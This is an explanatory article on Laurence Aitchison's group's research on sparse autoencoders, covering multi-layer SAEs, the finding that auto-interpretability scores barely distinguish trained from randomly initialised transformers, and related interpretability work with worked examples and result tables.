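# Laurence Aitchison's research on sparse autoencoders and what their features show about language models

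## Who is Laurence Aitchison, and what are sparse autoencoders meant to show?

Laurence Aitchison is a machine learning researcher at the University of Bristol. He is the senior author of three papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. One part might be active on legal terms, for example, and another on apostrophes. The three papers bear on whether such parts reflect computation the model has learned or only patterns in the text it was given.

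SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. People design the procedure by which a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Many researchers hope that studying a network's internals will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour, but Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough.

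### Aitchison's work and stated views

Laurence Aitchison is a Senior Lecturer in the School of Engineering Mathematics and Technology at the University of Bristol, where he also leads a project on future rainfall and floods, according to the university's page *Dr Laurence Aitchison*. Most of his research is in probabilistic machine learning, especially Bayesian methods, which keep track of how uncertain a model should be. He did his doctoral and postdoctoral research at the Gatsby unit in London and at Cambridge, according to the speaker's biography in SheffieldML's *Laurence Aitchison, Deep kernel methods*. According to a seminar notice from FCAI, a Finnish AI research centre, his group aims to show that much of deep learning is already Bayesian. Sparse autoencoders are a small part of his output, accounting for three of the 45 entries in ML Anthology's *Aitchison, Laurence*, which starts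 in 2014 with work on simulated networks of neurons.

Tim Lawson, Thomas Heap and Lucy Farnik each led one of the SAE papers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on every layer of a model. They released the paper in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for ordinary models with SAEs for models with random weights, and found that the usual scores were similar. They first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and presented it at ICLR in 2026. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs so that the connections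 between them are sparse. They released the paper in February 2025 and presented it that summer at ICML, another leading conference.

Aitchison is listed last on all three papers, the position that usually goes to a supervisor. According to the Jacobian paper's contribution statement, Aitchison and Farnik together conceived the idea and derived an efficient way to compute the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. Farnik wrote the training code and ran nearly all the experiments, while Lawson ran those on interpreting pairs of latents. Aitchison and Conor Houghton supervised, and all four wrote the text.

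Aitchison gives his views on AI risk in a short, undated statement on the page *Laurence Aitchison* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He expects strong AI "almost certainly within our lifetime", with large benefits for health care, education and the economy. He also writes that "the consequences could be dire" if people develop and deploy it carelessly. He doesn't estimate the probability of that outcome or describe a specific way it could happen.

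He thinks one way to reduce the risk is to understand how networks operate, so that researchers can perhaps tell how and when those networks begin to pose a danger. He counts both his mathematical theory of how infinitely wide networks learn and his work on SAEs as part of this effort. He wants to use SAEs to understand "the full network, and not just isolated circuits". A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one task.

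But Aitchison called instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, perhaps the most promising approach in the near term. This training often relies on a reward model, a second network that grades the language model's answers. His group uses Bayesian methods to estimate where the reward model had too little training data for its grades to be reliable. Training can then steer the language model away from answers in those regions.

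### What a language model holds inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that changes as the model processes the text. The list for one token at one point in the processing is called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small model that all three papers use, each activation vector has 512 numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it.

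Pythia is a family of open models that Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023 for research on how language models develop. Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. The family suits this kind of work because it includes similar models of many sizes, and because its makers also published the weights from before training, known as "step 0". These models are very small by 2026 standards. Lawson and colleagues also tried GPT-2 small and two newer models with two to three billion parameters, but none of the three papers examines a model close to the frontier.

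Each number in an activation vector often doesn't stand for any one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an influential SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Features are properties of the input, such as "this is a surname" or "this is inside a quotation". A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more features than that must give them overlapping directions. Activity along one direction then interferes with reading others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain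 that this helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so few interfere with one another.

For example, a network can represent three features in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each of the others is −0.5, and a network that sets negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. When two are active at that strength, the reading along each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as two features are rarely active together.

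### From a vector to a few latents and back

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input vector. The units in that layer are called latents, and each has an activation strength and a direction in the language model's activation space. Training an SAE does not establish whether a latent matches a feature that the language model actually represents.

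The Bristol papers use a kind called a TopK SAE. In symbols, for an activation vector *x*:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b))), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ turns the vector into one score per latent. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ holds the latents' directions. It multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original vector. The offset *b* shifts the vector before encoding and back afterwards.

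As an example, suppose an SAE with six latents and *k* = 2 encodes the vector (1.9, 2.4, 4.0). To keep the arithmetic short, the offset is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.90 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 2.40 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| E | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2.06 | 0 |
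| F | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.08 | 0 |

The score for D is 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.06. Only C and D remain, and the decoder returns 4.00 × (0, 0, 1) + 3.06 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), or about (1.84, 2.45, 4.00). The squared differences from the original add up to 0.0064, a very small error. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes slight adjustments to all the weights to lower this error on vectors from hundreds of millions of tokens or more.

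The example has an expansion factor of 2 because it has twice as many latents as the vector has numbers. Heap and colleagues mostly used an expansion factor of 64 and *k* = 32. On Pythia-70M, that means 32,768 latents, of which about one in a thousand is active for any given vector. Earlier SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, were trained with a penalty on the total activation of the latents, which encourages sparsity without fixing *k*.

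Training thus optimizes a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the vector using few latents. It does not take into account whether the latents mean anything to people or what later layers do with the vector. Because a latent's downstream effects play no part in training, Bricken and colleagues can use them afterwards as an independent check.

### Scoring a latent by its explanation

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to read through by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method, auto-interpretability scoring, in 2023. A program collects passages on which a latent is active, and a language model writes a short explanation of what they have in common. A language model then uses only that explanation to predict where the latent will be active in other text. The score measures how accurate those predictions are.

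In the original version, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. Cunningham and colleagues list such scores for the first five latents of one of their SAEs. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. One about parts of personal names scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no prediction.

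Predicting strengths token by token takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less, including "fuzzing", which the Heap and Farnik papers both use. In fuzzing, a program marks tokens in passages with special characters. The latent is active on the marked tokens in some passages but not in others. The judging model uses the explanation to classify each passage as correctly or incorrectly marked. If the explanation is "legal terms", the model should classify a mark on "court" in "the court ruled on Monday" as correct and a mark on "Monday" as incorrect.

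Heap and colleagues report the judge's success as an AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of correct marks the judge accepts against the share of wrong marks it accepts, as its standard for acceptance loosens. The area under it equals the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct mark above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a judge that ranks every correct mark above every wrong one gets 1. With three correct and three wrong marks there are nine pairs to compare, so a judge that orders eight of them correctly gets 0.89.

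A high score means a short description predicts when a latent is active. A low score is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be poor even if the latent is interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that latents in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, but their procedure did not give the explaining model this information.

### What it means to call a feature real

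Bricken and colleagues ask, without taking a side, whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. The question is difficult partly because "this feature is real" can mean that the feature describes the activations, that it arose through training, or that the model uses it to compute its output.

Low reconstruction error and good auto-interpretability scores support the claim about description, but an SAE can reconstruct data well using the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

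Researchers need an untrained model for comparison to show that a feature arose through training. Text has structure, and a network with random weights preserves some of it. If the word "the" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE may find a latent for "the" in a later layer even when the network is untrained. Heap and colleagues focused their study on this possibility.

To test whether a model uses a latent, researchers change the latent's activation while the model is running and watch the output. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English. They also studied sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should answer "Bob". They copied latent activations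 from a run with a different name into the original run, and the model's predictions moved towards those for the other name. This took fewer changes with SAE latents than with principal components, a standard statistical way of splitting up vectors. The apostrophe result covers one latent and the name experiment covers one simple task, so neither shows how many of an SAE's latents the model relies on.

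Use and learning do not always go together. Removing a latent from a random transformer may well change its output, even though the model has not been trained, and a trained model may hold information that its later layers ignore. Farnik and colleagues looked for evidence of both use and learning by measuring how strongly the latents going into an MLP affect those coming out, then repeating the measurement on a model with random weights.

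## Does a feature stay active as information passes through the layers?

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. If an early layer records that a word is a surname, that information should still be available to later layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore expected a latent to become active at one layer and stay active at later layers for the same token. Instead, they found that a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer varied between tokens.

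### Matching features between separate SAEs

Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer, so latent 40 at layer 3 has no particular connection to latent 40 at layer 4. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports more than 150 features with "coffee" in their descriptions across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1. Some of these may be the same feature at different layers, but the descriptions aren't enough to tell which.

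Duplicates also make circuits look more complicated than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model combines two features into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, one for each feature at each layer where it is present. Most of the arrows between these latents would only show a feature causing itself one layer later.

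One remedy is to match latents after training, for instance by pairing those with similar directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most residual stream features change relatively little across layers. Some matched features keep their meaning. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the written explanations of paired features had an average similarity of 0.68 when the features' directions were very similar, against 0.16 for weakly matched pairs. But matching by direction can miss a feature whose direction changes between layers.

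### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training one SAE on all layers, which they call a multi-layer SAE (MLSAE). Each token's vector at each layer is a separate training example, so a 1,000-token text passing through the six layers of Pythia-70M gives 6,000 examples of 512 numbers each. The MLSAE uses the same weights for all of them, and its input doesn't include a layer label. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every layer, and researchers can look at which layers activate it.

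They trained most of their MLSAEs on a billion tokens, with equal numbers of vectors from every layer. Their standard settings were an expansion factor of 64 and *k* = 32. Training one MLSAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same text.

The vectors get longer in later layers, which causes a problem for the usual squared error. If one vector is ten times as long as another, the same relative mistake produces a hundred times the squared error, so training would favour the late layers. The MLSAE instead minimizes the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the variance of the input:

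$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an FVU of 0.1 means that the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variance.

The group had first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers end to end, which for Pythia-70M would make one vector of 3,072 numbers. They dropped this design because it gives each latent a single activation per token across all layers, so it can't show a latent switching on or off between layers. They also doubted that one set of activations should describe every layer, since early layers mostly represent the token and its position, while later ones may represent more complex properties of the context.

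### How well the MLSAE reconstructs

An MLSAE is useful for this question only if it represents the layers about as well as ordinary SAEs do. Lawson and colleagues measured the FVU and how much the language model's loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the original vectors at one layer. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions.

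| Model | FVU | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

With natural logarithms, an added loss of 0.4 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. For Gemma 2 2B, the probability falls by more than three quarters, even though the group trained that MLSAE on about 2.5 billion tokens. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest FVU but the lowest added loss, so the FVU is a poor predictor of how much a reconstruction disturbs the model.

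But ordinary SAEs do similar damage. Lawson and colleagues report that for the first five layers of Pythia-70M, the MLSAE had an average FVU of 0.109 and an average added loss of 0.39. Five separate SAEs, each tested on the layer it was trained on, averaged 0.099 and 0.37. The MLSAE had only as many latents as one of the five. The separate SAEs did much worse on other layers. The one trained on the first layer had an FVU of 0.07 there, 0.38 on the second layer and 0.68 on the fifth. The comparison leaves out the sixth and last layer, whose vectors represent the model's prediction rather than an intermediate step.

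### Measuring how activity spreads over layers

To measure persistence, Lawson and colleagues turn a latent's activations into a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent *j* for token *t* at layer $\ell$, then the share belonging to that layer is:

$$P(L = \ell \mid T = t, J = j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out.

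Suppose a latent is active only at layer 1 for one token and only at layer 5 for another. The variance in the layer where it is active is 0 for each token alone. Pooling the two tokens with equal weight gives a mean layer of 3 and a variance of ((1 − 3)² + (5 − 3)²) / 2 = 4. A latent that is equally active at layers 1 to 5 for both tokens has a variance of 2, whether or not the tokens are pooled. The first latent has the larger pooled variance, but only the second stays active as information passes through the model.

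Deeper models allow larger variances, so the paper uses two ratios to compare models:

$$\text{pooled ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{single-token ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

The pooled ratio compares the average latent's spread across layers, taken over all its tokens, with the spread of all latents combined. It would be 0 if every latent were active at only one layer. The single-token ratio measures how much of a latent's spread occurs within a single token. In the example, it is 0 for the latent that jumps between layers and 1 for the latent that stays active.

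Over 10 million tokens, the pooled ratio was between 54 and 88%, and it generally rose with model size. The single-token ratio was about 1 to 10%, so at least 90% of a typical latent's spread came from the latent being active at different layers for different tokens. The paper's abstract describes the pooled variance as "about two orders of magnitude" greater than the variance for one token, which fits only the low end of that range, since a ratio of 10% is a tenfold difference.

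A latent can have a small single-token ratio and still be active at several layers. In a 24-layer model such as Pythia-410M, a latent whose activity spreads evenly over all layers across tokens has a pooled variance of about 48. If it is active at four neighbouring layers each time, its variance for one token is 1.25, giving a ratio under 3%. The evidence that latents are active at only one layer comes from plots of individual prompts. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a much larger proportion of latents were active at only one layer than in the pooled data.

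The trends are less certain than the basic contrast. As the MLSAE gets more latents, the pooled ratio rises, but the number of layers at which a latent is active often enough to pass a threshold falls, and so does the evenness of its activity across layers.

### Do the layers just use different coordinates?

Perhaps the information stays the same but each layer represents it in different directions. A latent has one fixed direction, so it would stop responding to a feature whose direction had rotated. If this were the whole explanation, aligning the layers' coordinates first should make latents stay active across more layers.

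Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer, the lens learns a matrix and an offset that convert the layer's vectors into a form the model's final step can use to predict the next token. The group applied these transformations before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder, using ready-made lenses for Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M.

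The effect was modest and mixed. The single-token ratio rose, as expected if the explanation is right, but the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41%. Some of the rise may be a side effect of that fall, because a latent's pooled variance is the denominator of the single-token ratio. The plots for individual prompts showed only a modest increase in activity at several layers.

Tests of separate SAEs on Pythia-70M also count against the explanation. If it were right, the tuned lens should have made an SAE trained on the first layer work better on the second. Lawson and colleagues found that the SAE did slightly worse, leaving 40% of the variance unexplained with the lens, compared with 38% without it.

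The tuned lens can't completely rule out a change of coordinates, though. It is trained to predict the next token, which does little to align information that the model is keeping for a later token.

### What could make a latent switch off

The paper concludes that representation drift, the change in how a model represents information from layer to layer, is "a significant obstacle to identifying meaningful computational variables with SAEs". Its experiments don't show how much of the switching comes from the language model and how much from the autoencoder.

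On one reading, the model really does re-encode information between layers, turning one feature into another or moving a feature to a new direction. The layer where this happens may depend on the token. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recalling a fact may rely heavily on middle layers, while completing a grammatical pattern may rely largely on early ones.

Alternatively, the feature may persist while the MLSAE splits it among several latents, each covering a few layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by measuring the cosine similarity of all pairs of latents, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. As a control, they made a set of random vectors with noisy copies, which produced a clear cluster of pairs with a similarity of about 0.5. The MLSAEs had slightly more similar pairs than purely random vectors but far fewer than this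 control, so they didn't contain large numbers of near-copies. But if a feature's direction changes a lot between layers, the latents that track it will also point in different directions, and this test won't find them.

The fixed *k* may also contribute, because a latent can switch off when 32 others score higher, even if its feature is still present. The paper doesn't test this for single tokens.

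### Other ways to define what layers share

An MLSAE treats a feature as the same at two layers only if it has the same direction. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) argue that sharing one SAE across layers may miss abstractions specific to certain layers. They give each layer its own latents and train these to predict the next layer's latents.

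Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a month after the MLSAE paper, identify a feature by the tokens that activate it. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate direction for every layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers. In a preliminary study of an 18-layer model, most latents' directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. This supports the idea that models re-encode persistent features. But the basic crosscoder is close to the joined-vector design that the Bristol group dropped, and neither can show a latent's activation changing from one layer to the next.

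Crosscoder latents may also span fewer layers than their weights suggest. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) took crosscoders that read eight layers and removed one layer's input at a time. On average, a latent's activation depended on only about two of the layers, although its output weights were similar in size at all eight. They roughly doubled the number of layers a latent depended on by linking the weights across layers and hiding random layers during training.

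*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the information two layers share as whatever a simple formula can predict about the later layer from the earlier one. The formula multiplies the earlier layer's vector by a matrix and adds an offset, and the later layer's SAE trains only on what this prediction misses. On Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, these predictions accounted for a large part of the variance in later layers. Much information therefore seems to carry forward in some form, even if MLSAE latents switch off.

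Because a ReSAE removes the predictable part, its latents represent what is new at each layer. Poduval and colleagues replaced the vectors at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once with reconstructions computed from the original vectors. ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but raised the model's loss less. When errors from one replaced layer could affect the next, ReSAEs did better only at *k* = 160 and above. On Gemma 2 9B, they added roughly half as much loss as ordinary SAEs when errors could carry forward in this way. Ordinary SAEs usually did better in a Pythia test of removing a misleading cue while keeping useful information, so removing what the layers share can also hurt performance.

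## Can the usual scores tell a trained transformer from a random one?

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random transformers and found that the usual scores were often about as good as those for trained transformers. If the scores measure learned features, they should be much worse for the random ones.

### Four altered versions of each model

The group used Pythia models of five sizes and compared each ordinary trained model with four altered versions:

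- Step 0 has Pythia's published weights from before training.
- The fully re-randomized version has new random weights throughout. The weights in each matrix have the same mean and variance as in the trained model.
- The partly re-randomized version keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens have when they enter the model, and the matrix that produces the final predictions. All other weights are random.
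- The noise control keeps the trained weights but replaces a token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token occurs, so "the" never enters as the same vector twice.

Both re-randomized versions keep the overall size of the trained weights, because that size affects how activations grow from layer to layer. They therefore retain something from training, so the step 0 model is a cleaner example of an untrained model. It also differed more from the trained model than they did on some measures, such as the total activation of the latents in larger models.

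The group sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote the explanations and then judged marked passages using them.

### Results by model size

The random models' auto-interpretability scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's, which stayed near the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap between trained and random models was clearest in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the random versions scored relatively low. It narrowed with model size, and for Pythia-6.9B the scores overlapped.

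Heap and colleagues show the averages only as plots, but their appendix gives individual scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B. The mean AUROC of these latents is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomized versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the noise control.

Reconstruction followed a similar pattern. SAEs explained far more of the variance in the random models than in the noise control. Reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer in the control and shrink in the other versions.

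The similarity remained when the group trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, and when they varied the expansion factor and *k* on Pythia-160M. They also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with an expansion factor of 2 and *k* = 4. These were clearly worse at reconstruction but had similar auto-interpretability scores, so an SAE can score well while missing much of the model's activity. However, severely undertrained SAEs, which saw only a million tokens, scored much lower in later layers.

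One common measure can't be used for this comparison at all. The loss-recovered score compares the damage from replacing activations with reconstructions to the damage from replacing them with zeros:

$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.4 with reconstructions and to 11.0 with zeros. The ratio is 0.4 / 8.0 = 0.05, so the reconstructions raise the loss by only 5% as much as zeros do. An untrained model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 and no performance for the SAE to preserve. If its predictions are just as uninformative with reconstructions or zeros, the loss doesn't change and the ratio is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

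### Latents that respond to a single token

Heap and colleagues expected latents from random models to be simpler, even where the scores were similar. They tested this by measuring how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the passages where the latent was most active and calculated the share $p_i$ of its total activation that fell on each token *i*. The entropy of these shares is:

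$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it didn't rise and was generally lower. In the noise control it was high throughout, because no token had a consistent vector for a latent to respond to.

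The 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B illustrate the difference. Each figure below is an average over eight latents. The entropies of individual latents range from 0 to 0.74, so the group apparently rescaled them instead of reporting them in bits.

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
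| Partly re-randomized | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In this small sample, averaging over all layers hides a difference between the trained and random models. The trained model's later latents respond to more varied tokens and are harder to explain than its early ones, while the random models' later latents still respond to very few tokens and are slightly easier to explain.

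For example, a latent in layer 24 of the fully re-randomized model is active on the word "vegetables", with an entropy of 0 and an AUROC of 0.96. A latent in layer 20 of the trained model is active on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. In plots of the larger sample, the trained model has more latents that, like the surname one, respond to varied tokens and have an accurate explanation. In the random models, latents that respond to more tokens generally have worse explanations.

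An explanation can also make a single-token latent sound more sophisticated than it is. One latent in step 0 is active on the token "old" and is explained as responding to a token that indicates age, but it is also active on the "old" in "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". The explanation still scores 0.97, presumably because it fits most uses of the token.

Other high scores are harder to understand. A latent in the fully re-randomized model has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.95, but all five passages shown for it contain "cou", as in "couple" or the French "découvrir". Either the judge was given quite different passages or something went wrong in the scoring. In a milder case from the trained model, a latent is active on "Kre" in names such as "Kreikas", but its explanation is about words starting with "Re".

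Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, because a latent that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy, as the noise control shows. Entropy is more informative alongside the auto-interpretability score, since a latent with high values on both responds to varied tokens that have something in common.

### Why random networks might look structured

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. The token vectors may already contain superposition, which random layers preserve, or the random layers may create or strengthen superposition.

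A layer that only multiplies by a matrix preserves sparsity. Suppose one feature is active at strength 3, so the vector is $3d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $3Wd$. The direction is different, but one feature still accounts for the whole vector. With several active features, the result is the sum of their new directions at the same strengths, so the number of active features stays the same.

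MLPs also contain a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so this argument doesn't fully cover them. Heap and colleagues therefore made artificial data with three sparse features in two dimensions and passed it through a random MLP. When the data is plotted, the points where one feature dominates lie along arms. The arms were still visible after the MLP, with fewer points between them, which suggests that the MLP may even sharpen the structure.

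They tested this on a larger scale using 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. For comparison, they used random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They trained SAEs on both datasets, before and after passing them through a random MLP, and measured how much variance the SAEs explained at a given level of sparsity.

Before the MLP, SAEs did much better on the data with sparse features than on the other set. After the MLP, they did only slightly better. The MLP's output was therefore fairly easy to describe with few latents even when its input had no sparse structure, which supports the second explanation.

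The group found a similar result with real word vectors from GloVe, which are trained separately from any transformer. SAEs did better on the word vectors than on random vectors, though by a smaller margin than with the artificial data, and they did better on both after a random MLP had transformed the vectors. But these networks are small and have no attention, and the group ran the word-vector test only once. The experiments don't establish which explanation matters more in a transformer.

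Creating sparse structure could explain good reconstruction, but it can't produce good auto-interpretability scores by itself. Those scores also require the activations to depend consistently on the text, as they do in every version except the noise control.

### From a claim about SAEs to a claim about scores

The January 2025 title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested a problem with SAEs themselves. That version of the paper reported that SAE latents were similarly interpretable for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers.

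The January 2026 version attributes the problem to the metrics. In the ICLR abstract, Heap and colleagues write that trained and random transformers get similar scores "in many settings" and call common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient". They recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random model and develop measures of how abstract a latent is.

Aitchison and his coauthors say that latents from trained models are more complex, especially in later layers, and that the average scores often miss this. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained transformers. They add that a random network still performs basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, which an SAE might describe accurately. The narrower claim about average scores fits the evidence better, since the entropy results differ between trained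 and random models. It rests on tests of one family of models, with one model writing the explanations.

### Earlier studies that found a difference

Two earlier comparisons distinguished trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer in 2023 and found that auto-interpretability scores separated the trained and random versions well. They could make little sense of the random model's latents that responded to more than one token. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, because the gap was also clearer in their smaller models.

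In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs for transformers trained on chess games with SAEs for versions with random weights. The SAEs for the trained models were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure. Heap and colleagues think chess may differ from language because useful concepts in chess don't have to be rare. A word like "serendipitous" seldom appears in text, but a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, may be fairly common.

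The type of test may matter as much as the data. In chess, latents can be checked against known facts, such as which piece is on a given square. A single move in the record of a game doesn't reveal the whole position, so a latent that recognizes only that move can't score well. In an auto-interpretability test, a latent scores well if a short description can predict when it activates, and activation on one particular token is among the easiest patterns to predict. On this view, the problem is mainly with automatic scoring rather than with SAEs.

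### Randomizing the SAE instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder weights at theirs in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

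Korznikov and colleagues asked whether good scores require a fully trained SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues asked whether they require a trained language model. Gemma's activations contain what the model has learned, so even a poor SAE can pick up some of it. A good score in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't mean the latent reflects only the text.

The different control also allowed a test of causal editing, which makes little sense for a model that has learned no facts. For example, the researchers copy latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

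The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability (measured here as the share of passages a judge classified correctly) and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. SAEs with completely frozen parts did worse. The table gives reconstruction results for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold, and editing results for BatchTopK SAEs, which select the largest scores across a batch of vectors.

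| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

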